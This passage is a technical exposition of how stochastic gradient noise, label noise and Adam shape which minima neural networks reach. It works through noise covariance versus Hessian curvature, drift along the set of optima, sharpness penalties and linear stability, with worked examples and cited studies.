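With a squared loss, write rᵢ = f(xᵢ; θ) − yᵢ for the prediction error on example i. The loss on that example is ½rᵢ² and its gradient is gᵢ = rᵢ∇f(xᵢ), where ∇f is the gradient of the model's output with respect to the parameters. Near an optimum the full gradient is negligible, so

C ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ rᵢ² ∇f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ.

When the errors are small, the Hessian H is approximately the same sum as C without the factors rᵢ². If the size of an example's error is also unrelated to its ∇f, then C ≈ 2L·H, where L is the training loss. The noise therefore grows with the loss and is strongest in the directions of highest curvature.

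Wu, Wang and Su (2022), in *The alignment property of SGD noise*, caution that this approximation cannot hold in general. They used a weaker measure, an alignment factor that equals 1 when the approximation is exact and stays above zero as long as the noise acts in the sharp directions. They proved that the factor is at least 1 for linear models with Gaussian inputs and unlimited data. In a convolutional network, it fell only from about 1.05 to 1.0 as they enlarged the network more than a hundredfold, so width does not seem to weaken the alignment.

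Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026), in *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature*, also corrected the claim that the noise covariance is proportional to the Hessian. In classification, the usual argument for this claim requires the model to give every training label a probability of 1, which no network with finite weights does. The units do not match either, because the noise covariance scales with the square of the loss and the Hessian scales with the loss. The two matrices do have nearly the same principal directions. Within a fully connected layer, the noise variance along a direction grows roughly as a power of the curvature there, with an exponent between 1 and 2 that is close to 1 for squared error and larger for cross-entropy. If the exponent were 1.5, a direction with 100 times the curvature would have 1,000 times the noise variance. Proportionality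 is therefore a fair approximation for squared error, and *When and How SignSGD Outperforms SGD* (2026) proves it up to constant factors in a solvable model.

In the two-weight model f(x) = abx, the alignment is exact. At the input 1, ∇f is (b, a), which is the steep direction at an optimum. It is perpendicular to the flat direction, (a, −b), which runs along the curve ab = 1. Batch noise therefore pushes the weights off the curve and never directly along it.

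### Noise that dies out and noise that persists

At an optimum that fits every example exactly, the batch noise is zero, so SGD stays there. With cross-entropy, the noise shrinks but never reaches zero.

Label noise keeps SGD's gradients noisy even where the model fits the clean targets. Suppose every step adds a fresh random error ε, with mean zero and standard deviation σ, to the target. At a setting that fits the clean targets, the gradient on example i is −ε∇f(xᵢ). Its average is zero, but its covariance is σ²H, where H is the Hessian of the clean loss. The noise covariance is therefore exactly proportional to the curvature, whereas for batch noise this is only approximately true. This is one reason theorists prefer to study label noise.

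Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, observed that SGD with fresh label noise is equivalent to ordinary SGD on a data set with two copies of each example, one with its label raised by a fixed amount and one with its label lowered by the same amount. No function can fit both labels, so the errors never vanish. Fixed label errors have this effect only if they contradict one another. If every input is distinct, an overparameterised model can memorise the wrong labels, and the noise dies out as before.

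Random label flips do the same for classification. With clean, separable labels, the logistic loss makes the weights grow without bound. *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* shows that flipping each label with probability p at every step makes the best output finite, at log((1 − p)/p), or about 1.39 for p = 0.2. The optima then lie at finite weights, and gradient noise remains even when the model classifies every example correctly.

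### Two weights and a noisy target

In the two-weight example, the clean target for the input 1 is 1. With label noise, the error at a given step is r = ab − 1 − ε, the gradient is (rb, ra), and the update is

a′ = a − ηrb and b′ = b − ηra.

Squaring both and subtracting gives

a′² − b′² = (a² − 2ηrab + η²r²b²) − (b² − 2ηrab + η²r²a²) = (a² − b²)(1 − η²r²).

The terms of order η cancel for each noisy target separately, which is the conservation law of gradient flow. The remaining term contains r², which is positive whether the target was too high or too low. Every step with a nonzero error therefore shrinks the imbalance a² − b² by a factor of 1 − η²r², provided that η|r| is small.

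With η = 0.01 and label noise with a standard deviation of 1, r² averages about 1 once the weights are near the curve ab = 1, so each step removes about 0.01% of the imbalance. The imbalance halves in ln 2/0.0001, or about 7,000 steps. The next table starts from the point that gradient flow reaches from (0.1, 3) and uses exactly 1 for the average of r².

| Steps along the curve | a² − b² | Sharpness a² + b² |
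|---|---|---|
| 0 | −8.99 | 9.21 |
| 7,000 | −4.46 | 4.89 |
| 14,000 | −2.22 | 2.99 |
| 28,000 | −0.55 | 2.07 |
| 70,000 | −0.01 | 2.00 |

The descent from (0.1, 3) to the curve takes a few dozen steps. The clean loss then stays near its minimum while the sharpness falls by more than a factor of four. Without label noise, the descent removes only about 0.03% of the imbalance, and then the drift stops.

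Averaging over a batch of B independent noisy targets divides the variance of the error by B, so the drift takes B times as many steps. *On regularization of gradient descent, layer imbalance and flat minima* (2020) finds the same rule for linear networks, where the imbalance between layers goes to zero at a rate proportional to the variance of the SGD noise. In *Learning the identity* (2026), Arditi, Xie and colleagues ran almost the same experiment, with random inputs as well as noisy targets, η = 0.01 and a batch of one. Their four runs dropped quickly onto the hyperbola and then drifted along it to (1, 1) or (−1, −1), depending on where they started. Their loss omits the factor ½, which doubles every gradient and makes the drift about four times as fast.

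The cancellation depends on the noise being a gradient. If each step instead added independent Gaussian noise of equal size to both weights, it would push the imbalance randomly in either direction, and nothing would cancel these pushes. According to *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023), SGD sends the imbalance to zero, whereas this Gaussian noise makes it diverge. Simulating SGD as gradient descent plus white noise can therefore give the opposite result.

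The same algebra applies to any two groups of weights u and w for which scaling one up and the other down leaves the function unchanged. For every batch, the inner product of u with its gradient equals that of w with its gradient, so the first-order terms cancel again and one step changes ‖u‖² − ‖w‖² by exactly η² times the difference between the squared gradient norms. Noise thus enlarges the group with the larger gradients relative to the other until the gradients balance. *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2024) extends the rule to other continuous symmetries. In a two-layer linear network, *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* found that the gradient noise balanced exactly but the weight norms only approximately.

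### A modified loss for finite steps

The two-weight calculation relied on a symmetry. A more general method compares a gradient step with the path of gradient flow to find the loss that the step actually descends. *Implicit Gradient Regularization* (Barrett and Dherin, 2020) does this for full-batch gradient descent.

Start at θ, with gradient g and Hessian H, and follow gradient flow for a time η. The velocity is −g at first. As θ moves, the gradient changes, and the velocity changes at the rate Hg. The flow therefore arrives at

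θ − ηg + (η²/2)Hg,

up to terms of order η³. A gradient step arrives at θ − ηg. It misses the second-order term because it uses the initial gradient all the way.

To find a flow that does match the step, add a small correction ηv to the velocity. Over a time η this adds η²v to the displacement, so the correction must satisfy v = −½Hg. The gradient of ‖g‖² is 2Hg, so v is −¼ times the gradient of ‖g‖². The corrected flow is thus ordinary gradient flow on a modified loss:

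L(θ) + (η/4)‖∇L(θ)‖².

One step of gradient descent differs from this flow by order η³, compared with η² for the original flow.

For a single weight with loss ½θ² and η = 0.1, a gradient step from θ = 1 goes to 0.9. In the same time, gradient flow on this loss reaches 0.9048, while gradient flow on the modified loss, 0.525θ², reaches 0.9003, much closer to the gradient step's 0.9.

The added term penalises steep regions along the path, but it is zero wherever the gradient is zero. The modified loss therefore has the same global optima as the original, and the term can affect which one full-batch gradient descent reaches only by changing the path it takes. Barrett and Dherin showed this in the two-weight model, where the term is (η/2)(a² + b²)L and larger steps led to optima with smaller norms, without any batch noise. They also note that the term does not help gradient descent escape from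 a local minimum.

### What batches add to the modified loss

Smith and colleagues extended the calculation to one epoch of SGD with shuffled batches. Let the epoch have m = n/B batches, with gradients gₖ and Hessians Hₖ. The second batch acts on weights that the first has already moved, the third on weights that two batches have moved, and so on. To second order, the epoch displaces the weights by

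−mηg + η² Σ Hⱼgₖ, summed over all pairs in which batch k comes before batch j.

The second-order term depends on the order of the batches. Every order has a reverse, in which each pair appears the other way round, so averaging over all orders gives half the sum over all pairs of different batches. That equals half of m²Hg minus half of the sum of Hₖgₖ. The piece with m²Hg is exactly the second-order term of gradient flow run for the whole epoch. The leftover, −(η²/2) Σₖ Hₖgₖ, is a gradient again, and dividing it by the duration mη of the epoch gives the modified loss

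L(θ) + (η/4m) Σₖ ‖gₖ‖².

The penalty is now the average squared gradient of the batches. Since a batch gradient is the full gradient plus noise, the average splits in two. Smith and colleagues also averaged over the way the data fall into batches, and obtained

L + (η/4)‖∇L‖² + (η/4B) · (n − B)/(n − 1) · tr C,

where tr C is the total variance of the per-example gradients. The middle term is the one that full-batch descent already has. The last term belongs to batch noise and vanishes at B = n. It favours places where the examples agree about which way to go.

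At an optimum that fits every example, all the gₖ are zero and so is the whole penalty. The variance term can make a difference among optima only if some noise is left, as with fresh label noise. There the average squared gradient of one example is σ² times the trace of the Hessian. The penalty on the set of optima is therefore

(ησ²/4B) · tr H.

Arditi and colleagues call the loss with this kind of term the entropic loss. In the two-weight example, tr H is a² + b², and descending the penalty along the curve B = 1 shrinks the imbalance by a fraction η²σ² per step, which matches the exact algebra.

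*Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent* (2023) stresses that Smith and colleagues' result is an expectation over the shuffling of an epoch, so it describes the average over many possible runs. For the particular batches of a single run, the paper derives a separate correction for each step from the gradient of the current batch.

### Slow drift along the set of optima

The modified loss comes from matching a single step or a single epoch. Other work studies where SGD goes over a very long time after the loss has stopped falling.

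The set of optima is like the floor of a valley that is level along its length, with walls steeper in some places than in others. Label noise keeps pushing the weights a little way up the walls, and the gradient pulls them back. Let u be the displacement from the floor, h the curvature across the valley, η the step size and σ² the variance of the label noise. With a batch size of one, each step multiplies u by 1 − ηh and adds noise of variance η²σ²h. These effects balance when u² averages about ησ²/2. This value doesn't depend on h because steeper walls increase both the noise and the pull back to the floor, and the two increases cancel.

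At a displacement u, the loss is ½hu². If h changes along the valley, the loss also slopes along the valley, by ½u² times the rate at which h changes. This slope depends on u², so it has the same sign on both walls. The pushes along the valley therefore always go towards the flatter stretch, while the pushes across it average out to zero. With the average value of u², the mean push is equivalent to gradient descent on (ησ²/4)h, which is the variance penalty again. With many curved directions, the trace of the Hessian replaces h.

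The displacement across the valley settles in about 1/(ηh) steps, but the drift is much slower. It covers a distance proportional to η² per step, so it needs about 1/η² steps, times constants that depend on the problem, to move the model a noticeable distance. Ignoring those constants, this is 10,000 steps for η = 0.01 and a million for η = 0.001.

Blanc and colleagues gave the first proof of this kind. For models with bounded derivatives up to third order, they showed that a zero-error optimum attracts label-noise SGD only if it locally minimises, among the optima, the average squared norm of ∇f over the training inputs. At zero-error optima, this average equals the trace of the Hessian up to a constant factor. Their proof is local because it follows SGD for only about η^−1.6 steps, in which the weights move about η^0.4, a distance that goes to zero with the step size η.

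*Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* joined many such local stretches into a path of real length. It proves that SGD with fresh label noise reaches, in a number of steps polynomial in the desired accuracy, the neighbourhood of an approximate stationary point of L + λR. Here λ = ησ²/B, and R is a sum over the eigenvalues hᵢ of the Hessian:

R = −(1/2η) Σᵢ log(1 − ηhᵢ/2) = Σᵢ (hᵢ/4 + ηhᵢ²/16 + …).

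For small steps, R is a quarter of the trace. Larger steps penalise the largest eigenvalues disproportionately. An eigenvalue with ηh = 1 counts about 1.4 times as much as it would in the trace formula, and one with ηh = 1.8 counts about 2.6 times as much. As η approaches 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue, that eigenvalue dominates the sum. A larger step therefore changes both the speed of the drift and the kind of sharpness it reduces.

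Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, took the step size to zero and speeded up time to compensate. They replaced the weights at each moment with the optimum that gradient flow would reach from there, which discards the fast fluctuation across the valley and keeps the position along it. After T/η² steps, this position converges in distribution to a continuous random process that stays on the set of optima. The theorem covers any noise covariance, and the limit depends on which noise it is:

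- With label noise, the randomness along the set disappears. What remains is a deterministic flow downhill in the trace of the Hessian, at σ²/4 times its slope along the set. In the two-weight example the imbalance decays as e^(−σ²T), the same rate as before.
- With noise of equal strength in every direction, the weights diffuse randomly along the set and also drift, this time towards a smaller product of the non-zero eigenvalues.

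The modified loss can mislead in the second case. If the noise has equal strength everywhere, its total variance is the same at every optimum, so a penalty on that variance predicts no drift. The drift appears only in the longer calculation. In general, there may be no function that SGD descends. *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* constructs an example in which minibatch SGD cycles forever. Arditi and colleagues do not prove that SGD converges to the minimisers of their entropic loss. The prediction closely matched their main experiments, but the learned weights departed from it in runs with non-commuting covariance matrices. They say that nobody yet knows in general when the prediction is reliable.

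### How much the theory asks for

All of these results limit the step size, some more strictly than others. Smith and colleagues assume that ηn/B, the length of an epoch in gradient-flow time, is small. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, the best step size at a batch size of 32 was 2⁻⁶, which makes ηn/B about 24. They call the assumption an extreme approximation and accept that higher-order terms may matter in practice. Li and colleagues prove their result only in the limit of vanishing step size, while *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* allows steps of ordinary size as long as ησ²/B is small.

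With small steps, the theory also applies only within one basin of the loss. Li and colleagues note that jumping to another should take a number of steps exponential in 1/η. The drift therefore selects only among connected optima, and the starting point still determines which connected set the model is in.

The argument requires a smooth loss, with three continuous derivatives in Li and colleagues' version, and a Hessian with the same rank at every optimum on the set. Cooper's surfaces of optima for smooth activations meet these conditions, but ReLU networks do not, because their activation has a kink. Blanc and colleagues still analysed a two-layer ReLU network by setting the derivative at the kink to zero, so for those networks the argument is closer to a well-supported heuristic than to a theorem.

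The most demanding requirement is that the noise persist for a very long time. With η = 0.01, label noise of standard deviation 1 and a batch of 128, the imbalance in the two-weight example halves in about 890,000 steps, or about 2,300 passes through 50,000 images. Without label noise, the noise of SGD lasts only until the model fits its data.

Momentum speeds up the drift. Cowsik, Can and Glorioso (2022), in *Flatter, Faster*, estimated how both time scales change with the momentum parameter β, the share of each update that carries over into the next. The time for the drift shrinks in proportion to (1 − β)², so β = 0.9 cuts it by a factor of about 100. The time for the fluctuations to settle grows like 1/(1 − β). Raising β further helps until the two times are equal, when 1 − β is proportional to η^(2/3). For η = 0.001 and a proportionality constant of 1, that is β = 0.99.

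## Which solutions the noise favours

The drift along the set of global optima ends where the noise penalty can't fall any further. The solution there is sparse or flat in some models and sharp in others, depending on how the weights combine to produce the output, how the noise is spread across the outputs, and which optimiser is used.

### A smaller start in diagonal networks

A diagonal linear network has coefficients wᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ². Gradient flow keeps each product uᵢvᵢ at α², where α is the starting scale, and a smaller α gives a sparser solution.

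SGD doesn't conserve the product uᵢvᵢ. For a batch of one example with error r and loss ¼r², a step multiplies uᵢ by 1 − ηrxᵢ and vᵢ by 1 + ηrxᵢ, so it multiplies their product by 1 − η²r²xᵢ². The first-order terms cancel, as they did for the imbalance in the two-weight example, and the second-order term always shrinks the product. A full-batch step replaces rxᵢ with its average over all examples. Positive and negative terms largely cancel in that average, so the product shrinks much less.

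Pesme, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2021), in *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks*, turned this into a theorem about stochastic gradient flow, a continuous-time random process with approximately the noise covariance of SGD. If the step size is small enough, the process converges with high probability to a zero-loss solution. That solution is the one gradient flow would have reached from the smaller starting scale

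αᵢ = α · exp(−2ηsᵢ ∫L dt),

where sᵢ is the average of xᵢ² over the training inputs and the integral adds up the training loss over the whole run. An exponent of −2.3 is therefore worth a start ten times smaller. Slow training helps here, because a loss that stays high for longer gives a larger integral and a sparser solution.

In a test of the formula on 40 examples with 100 inputs each, of which only five mattered, SGD from α = 0.01 generalised better than gradient descent from the same start. When gradient descent was run again from the effective starting scale, computed from SGD's recorded losses, it ended at nearly the same solution as SGD. The formula can't predict a run in advance because it needs the losses from that run.

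Pesme and colleagues expect this benefit to disappear as α grows, because the loss integral would go to zero and SGD and gradient descent would reach the same solution. They saw this in experiments but did not prove it. Fresh label noise prevents this by adding its own variance to the loss in the exponent, so the effective start keeps shrinking for as long as the noise lasts.

Noise and a small start can lead to different solutions, because sᵢ makes the coefficients of large inputs shrink faster. In the earlier example with input (1, 2) and target 5, gradient flow from a tiny start ends near (0, 2.5). Fresh label noise shrinks the second coefficient's product four times as fast as the first's, and the drift ends at (5, 0). For the loss ½r², the Hessian trace is 20 at (5, 0) and 40 at (0, 2.5). The two effects agree when the inputs have similar scales, as they did in the experiment.

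### Noise that scales with the weights

Label noise pulls weights towards zero in these models because it changes each weight in proportion to the weight's size. A weight that rises by 10% and then falls by 10% ends at 99% of its original value. Many such random changes shrink every weight, and the gradient restores only those needed to fit the data. Gaussian noise of equal strength in every direction moves a weight of 0.001 as far as a weight of 10, so it has no such pull.

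*Shape Matters* (HaoChen, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proves results for both label noise and Gaussian noise in a model with coefficients wⱼ = vⱼ², where a few of the true coefficients equal 1 and the rest are zero. SGD with fresh label noise recovers the true solution to any chosen accuracy from an arbitrarily large initialisation, provided the step size falls in three stages and there are enough examples, a number that depends mainly on how many coefficients are non-zero. Gradient descent without noise overfits from the same initialisation. With Gaussian noise, if there are at most a third as many examples as coefficients, the process has no stationary distribution, even when every true coefficient is zero, because the low-loss region has infinite volume.

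HaoChen and colleagues conclude that noise can produce two separate biases. Any noise can knock a model out of sharp minima. Noise whose variance depends on the parameters also drives the model towards parameters where that variance is low. In the model they study, only the second bias leads to the correct solution, because many overfitted solutions have moderate curvature and the first bias does not rule them out.

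Their theorem requires extreme noise, of order τ²d² for a starting scale τ and d coefficients. With τ = 1 and d = 100 that is about 10,000, while the targets are single-digit numbers. But the qualitative contrast between label noise and Gaussian noise also appeared in an ordinary image classifier, VGG19 trained on CIFAR-100. Large batches performed worse than small ones. Adding label noise to large-batch training recovered the small-batch result, an improvement of about 15%. Gaussian noise gave an improvement of about 2%, even after they tuned its strength.

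### Large steps as a source of lasting noise

Few people add label noise in practice, and the noise of ordinary SGD fades as the model fits its data. In *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features*, Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues (2022) proposed that large step sizes keep this noise from fading. They showed that an SGD step on a squared loss equals a full-batch step on labels with random errors, whose variance is proportional to the current loss. With a large step size, the loss soon plateaus and stays there until the step size drops. During the plateau, SGD should therefore behave like full-batch descent with label noise of constant strength.

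The test error of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 ranged from 12% to 35% depending on the step size and its schedule. Staying longer on the plateau lowered the test error even though the training loss did not improve. The runs used no momentum or data augmentation, but they did use weight decay, so they don't isolate the effect of noise.

For diagonal networks, the explanation agrees with Pesme and colleagues' formula, in which a long plateau greatly increases the loss integral. For other architectures, Andriushchenko and colleagues conjectured that the noise shrinks the gradients of the model's output with respect to its weights where they aren't needed to fit the data. In a ReLU network, this would leave each hidden unit active on as few training examples as possible. Their experiments on networks of increasing complexity agreed with the conjecture, but the general claim remained unproved.

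### How two-layer networks share out a function

The first proof that label noise simplifies a fairly general nonlinear network came in 2024. Gatmiry, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Bias via Global Convergence of Sharpness Minimization*, studied the model

f(x) = Σⱼ φ(θⱼ·x),

with m hidden units whose output weights stay at 1. The activation φ must have positive first and third derivatives, as z³ + z does, and must satisfy a further condition that bounds its second derivative. The inputs must be linearly independent, which requires at least as many dimensions as examples. Under these conditions, label-noise SGD with small enough steps comes arbitrarily close to the lowest Hessian trace on the whole set of optima, from any start. At that lowest point, all m units receive the same input on any given training example i, namely φ⁻¹(yᵢ/m).

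For inputs of length 1, the trace is proportional to the sum of φ′(z)² over all units and examples, where z is the unit's input. Let s = φ(z) be the unit's contribution to the output. The units' contributions on example i must add up to yᵢ. The second derivative of φ′(z)² with respect to s is 2φ‴(z)/φ′(z), which is positive by assumption, so φ′(z)² is convex in s and an equal split minimises the sum. For example, with φ(z) = z³ + z, three units and a target of 6, an equal split has each unit contribute 2 and gives a sum of 48. If one unit contributes all 6, the sum is about 83.

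The same calculation gives the opposite result for ReLU units with fixed output weights. Their φ′ is 1 when a unit is active and 0 otherwise, so the sum counts the active pairs of units and examples, and it falls when fewer units are active on each example. Andriushchenko and colleagues conjectured this pattern. Whether noise spreads a function evenly over the units or concentrates it in a few therefore depends on the activation, and either outcome can be called "simple".

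The theorem covers only the units' behaviour on the training inputs. As in linear regression, the component of each θⱼ perpendicular to those inputs never changes, so units that started out different can still differ on new data. When Gatmiry and colleagues used more examples than dimensions, a case the theorem does not cover, the units gathered into a few groups.

Label noise can also take a wide network out of the lazy regime, where its weights barely move. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, in *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD*, trained both layers of the model aᵀWx from a standard lazy start. One step on an example with error r changes ‖wᵢ‖² − aᵢ², the imbalance between the input weights and the output weight of unit i, by

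η²r² (aᵢ²‖x‖² − (wᵢ·x)²).

In this set-up aᵢ starts close to zero and wᵢ has length about 1, so the second term dominates and nearly every step shortens wᵢ. Once all the weights are small, the network behaves as if it had been initialised with small weights, and its units turn towards the true solution.

The proof of this second phase replaces SGD with plain gradient descent, and the final convergence result assumes that the units have already aligned perfectly. The first phase requires a step size below C⁻⁹⁶ for a sufficiently large constant C. Even with C = 2, this limit would be about 10⁻²⁹, so the theorem describes a mechanism rather than a realistic training run. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 without momentum or weight decay, flipping a fresh 5% to 20% of the labels at each step raised test accuracy by about 1.5%. The resulting networks also kept more of their accuracy when some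 of their weights were pruned.

### Fluctuation and sharpness

All of these proofs concern models with a single output, where fresh label noise makes the penalty on batch noise proportional to the Hessian trace, so minimising one minimises the other. This proportionality is the basis for the common claim that SGD favours flat minima, but it does not hold when a model has several outputs with different amounts of noise.

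Suppose the noise in output k has variance λₖ and is independent of the input and of the noise in other outputs. At an optimum the model's errors consist of this noise alone. Let Gₖ be the average squared length of the gradient of output k with respect to the weights. Then the sharpness T, measured by the Hessian trace, and the gradient fluctuation S, the average squared length of the loss gradient on one example, are

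T = Σₖ Gₖ and S = Σₖ λₖGₖ.

Sharpness weights every output equally, whereas fluctuation weights each output by its noise. S therefore lies between T times the smallest noise variance and T times the largest. (The paper discussed next prints this inequality with S and T exchanged.) If all the λₖ are equal, S and T are proportional. If they differ, a model can lower S by making its noisier outputs less sensitive to the weights, even if this makes its less noisy outputs much more sensitive.

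Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, worked out the consequences for linear networks of any depth. They assumed that SGD with small steps ends where S is lowest on the set of optima, as the modified loss predicts. Under that assumption, every possible end point has the same Hessian eigenvalues, wherever SGD starts. These end points are the flattest optima if and only if the label noise is equal across outputs. Otherwise they are sharper, by an amount that has no upper limit.

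The smallest example is a two-layer network that must learn the identity on two independent inputs of variance 1. Let the first layer multiply the two inputs by a₁ and a₂, and let the second layer divide by the same numbers. Then

T = 2(a₁² + a₂² + 1/a₁² + 1/a₂²),

which is lowest, at 8, when a₁ = a₂ = 1. The fluctuation is

S = (λ₁ + λ₂)(a₁² + a₂²) + 2(λ₁/a₁² + λ₂/a₂²),

which is lowest when aₖ⁴ equals λₖ divided by the average noise variance. The table gives the solution with the lowest fluctuation when the noise on the first output has a standard deviation of 1.

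| Standard deviation of noise on output 2 | a₁ | a₂ | Hessian trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 8.0 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 1.16 | 9.5 |
| 10 | 0.38 | 1.19 | 18.7 |
| 100 | 0.12 | 1.19 | 145.7 |

The solution with a trace of 8 fits the data equally well in every row. In larger linear networks, the trace at the end point grows at least as fast as the square root of the ratio of the largest to the smallest noise variance, and at most in proportion to that ratio. The largest Hessian eigenvalue has bounds of the same form, at least when the noise, the inputs and the target map share the same principal directions.

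Because the final sharpness doesn't depend on where training starts, a rise or fall in sharpness during one run is weak evidence of what SGD favours. The direction of the change depends on whether the network starts flatter or sharper than its end point. Scaling up the targets can make sharpness rise in a network where it would otherwise fall.

Xu and colleagues trained a linear network with unequal label noise, and its sharpness rose steadily. When they switched from SGD to full-batch gradient descent partway through, the rise stopped. Full-batch gradient descent also tends to increase sharpness as it fits the data, but its penalty term is zero at an optimum, so it cannot cause the later rise. The result is good evidence that batch noise causes the sharpening in a linear network. They did not report the same test for nonlinear networks.

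The link between unequal noise and sharpness also held in fully connected, recurrent and transformer networks, on regression and classification tasks. As the noise became more unequal, the trace rose relative to an equal-noise run. It levelled off at extreme inequality, which Xu and colleagues attribute to runs that were too short. They also conjecture that unequal noise may explain sharpening in language models, where a word like "the" is easier to predict than a noun or verb. Their theory keeps only the first correction in the step size, so very large steps might suppress the sharpening.

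In this theory, label noise includes any training error that the model cannot remove, such as error from inherent uncertainty about the next word of a text. An overparameterised classifier that memorises fixed labels has little such error left, so the prediction matters less for it.

### Learning the identity

Arditi and colleagues studied the identity task in more detail, using a linear residual network, in which each layer adds a learned change to its input:

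f(x) = (I + W₂)(I + W₁)x.

Setting both weight matrices to zero solves the task exactly, but so does any pair in which the second matrix undoes the first. SGD generally doesn't end at zero weights.

When the label noise is equal across outputs, the fluctuation is lowest if the first factor I + W₁ is orthogonal, meaning that it preserves the length of every input. All orthogonal factors have the same fluctuation, so the initialisation determines which one training reaches. In 16 runs with 16-dimensional inputs, the learned factors were almost exactly orthogonal but not close to the identity. Adding weight decay of 0.01, which does distinguish between orthogonal factors, brought them close to the identity.

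When the noise is unequal, each singular value of the first factor is the fourth root of the ratio of the corresponding noise variance to the average variance. An output with one sixteenth of the average noise variance has a singular value of ½ in the first factor and 2 in the second. The values that SGD learned closely followed this rule. Weight decay pulls the singular values towards 1. At a strength of ηd/B, where d is the number of inputs and B the batch size, it moves the ½ to about 0.79, but no finite strength moves it all the way to 1.

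In a three-layer network, the noise shapes only the first and last layers. The first layer alone and the first two layers combined both contain the same fourth-root factor, so it cancels out of the middle layer, leaving that layer orthogonal up to an overall scale. The same cancellation occurs in every inner layer of a deeper network.

The way the weights enter the network can matter more than the noise. Arditi and colleagues replaced each weight matrix W with a product AB of two trainable matrices, which leaves the set of possible functions unchanged. The gradient for A now contains B as a factor, and the gradient for B contains A. If both are zero, every example's gradient is zero however noisy its label, and this is the only optimum where that happens. In experiments that began from the same non-zero map, the version with products collapsed to zero without weight decay, under both equal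 and unequal noise, while the ordinary version did not. Residual layers with ReLUs between the two matrices also collapsed.

These predictions describe the end point but don't prove that SGD reaches it. Training used fresh examples at every step, so the results don't directly apply to an overparameterised model trained repeatedly on a fixed data set.

### Adam's end point

Most large models train with Adam instead of SGD. Adam keeps a running average of each parameter's gradient and another of its squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. It therefore takes smaller steps, relative to the gradient, for parameters with large or noisy gradients.

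*Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (Li, Wen and Lyu, 2025) showed how Adam's scaling of each parameter's steps changes the drift under fresh label noise. At an optimum, the average squared gradient of parameter j is proportional to Hⱼⱼ, its diagonal entry in the Hessian, so Adam divides that parameter's steps by a multiple of √Hⱼⱼ. SGD drifts down the slope of the trace, Σⱼ Hⱼⱼ. Adam's drift divides each term in that slope by √Hⱼⱼ, and ∇Hⱼⱼ/√Hⱼⱼ = 2∇√Hⱼⱼ, so Adam settles only where Σⱼ √Hⱼⱼ is stationary along the set of optima.

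In the two-weight example, SGD and Adam favour the same solutions. On the curve ab = 1, SGD minimises a² + b² and Adam minimises |a| + |b|, and both are lowest at a = b = 1 and a = b = −1. The two methods can favour different solutions in a diagonal network. When every input is +1 or −1, SGD with label noise minimises the sum of |wᵢ| and Adam minimises the sum of √|wᵢ|, which favours sparse solutions more strongly. For a single example with input (1, 1) and target 2, the solutions (1, 1) and (2, 0) both have an absolute sum of 2, so SGD's criterion does not separate them. Their sums of square roots are 2 and about 1.41, so Adam's criterion selects (2, 0) over (1, 1).

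Li, Wen and Lyu confirmed the advantage on a problem with 10,000 coefficients, of which 50 were non-zero. Adam's test loss dropped sharply towards zero at about 420 training examples, while SGD's declined gradually with more data. The advantage depends on the sparse structure lining up with individual parameters. In matrix factorisation with two and five layers, where the true matrix had low rank, Adam reached a lower Σⱼ √Hⱼⱼ than SGD but a higher trace and a higher test error. Minimising the trace favours low-rank solutions in this problem because the trace is linked to the nuclear norm, whereas Σⱼ √Hⱼⱼ depends on the choice of coordinates and need not favour them.

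The analysis follows Adam for about 1/η² steps near a smooth set of optima. It requires 1 − β₂ to shrink in proportion to η², where β₂ controls how slowly the average of squared gradients changes. It leaves out weight decay, so it doesn't cover AdamW, the standard variant for language models. Momentum, which β₁ controls, doesn't affect where the drift ends.

Over shorter runs, before the slow drift matters, Adam's bias can even point towards sharper regions. Cattaneo and Shigida derived the correction that Adam's memory of past gradients adds to each update, in *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam* (Cattaneo and Shigida, 2026). Their measure of sharpness is neither the trace nor the largest eigenvalue but the sum of the absolute entries of the gradient, which approximates how much the loss can rise when every parameter moves by the same small amount. In full-batch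 training the coefficient on this measure is

β₁/(1 − β₁) − β₂/(1 − β₂),

and a negative value pushes the model towards sharper regions. The default settings, β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, give 9 − 999 = −990. Full-batch gradient descent has the opposite tendency, because its correction penalises large gradients.

Batch noise adds terms that counteract this push. The balance depends on how the batch size compares with the noise scale, which is the total variance of the per-example gradients divided by the squared length of the full gradient. If the batch is much larger than twice the noise scale, raising β₂ weakens the bias towards flatness. If it is much smaller, raising β₂ strengthens the bias. Cattaneo and Shigida saw this reversal in a small transformer trained until it overfitted, and in a 280-million-parameter Llama-3 model trained on about 25 billion tokens without repeating data. Their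 derivation replaces each parameter's ratio of noise to signal with one average, so they offer it as a guide to the direction of the effect, not its size.

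## Solutions that large steps cannot hold

At step size η, batch noise takes about 1/η² steps to move a model noticeably along the set of optima, and many runs end before then. But gradient descent cannot stay at an optimum where the loss curves too steeply for the step size, and it can leave such an optimum within a few dozen steps, with or without noise.

### The limit for full-batch gradient descent

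Near an optimum, the loss along each principal direction of the Hessian is approximately ½hu², where h is the eigenvalue for that direction and u is the distance from the optimum. The gradient is hu, so one step changes u to

(1 − ηh)u.

If ηh is below 1, the step stops short of the optimum. If ηh is between 1 and 2, the step overshoots but lands closer than it started. If ηh is above 2, each step lands further away on the other side. Gradient descent therefore stays near an optimum only if the largest Hessian eigenvalue is at most 2/η. Researchers call such an optimum linearly stable, because the argument uses a linear approximation of the gradient.

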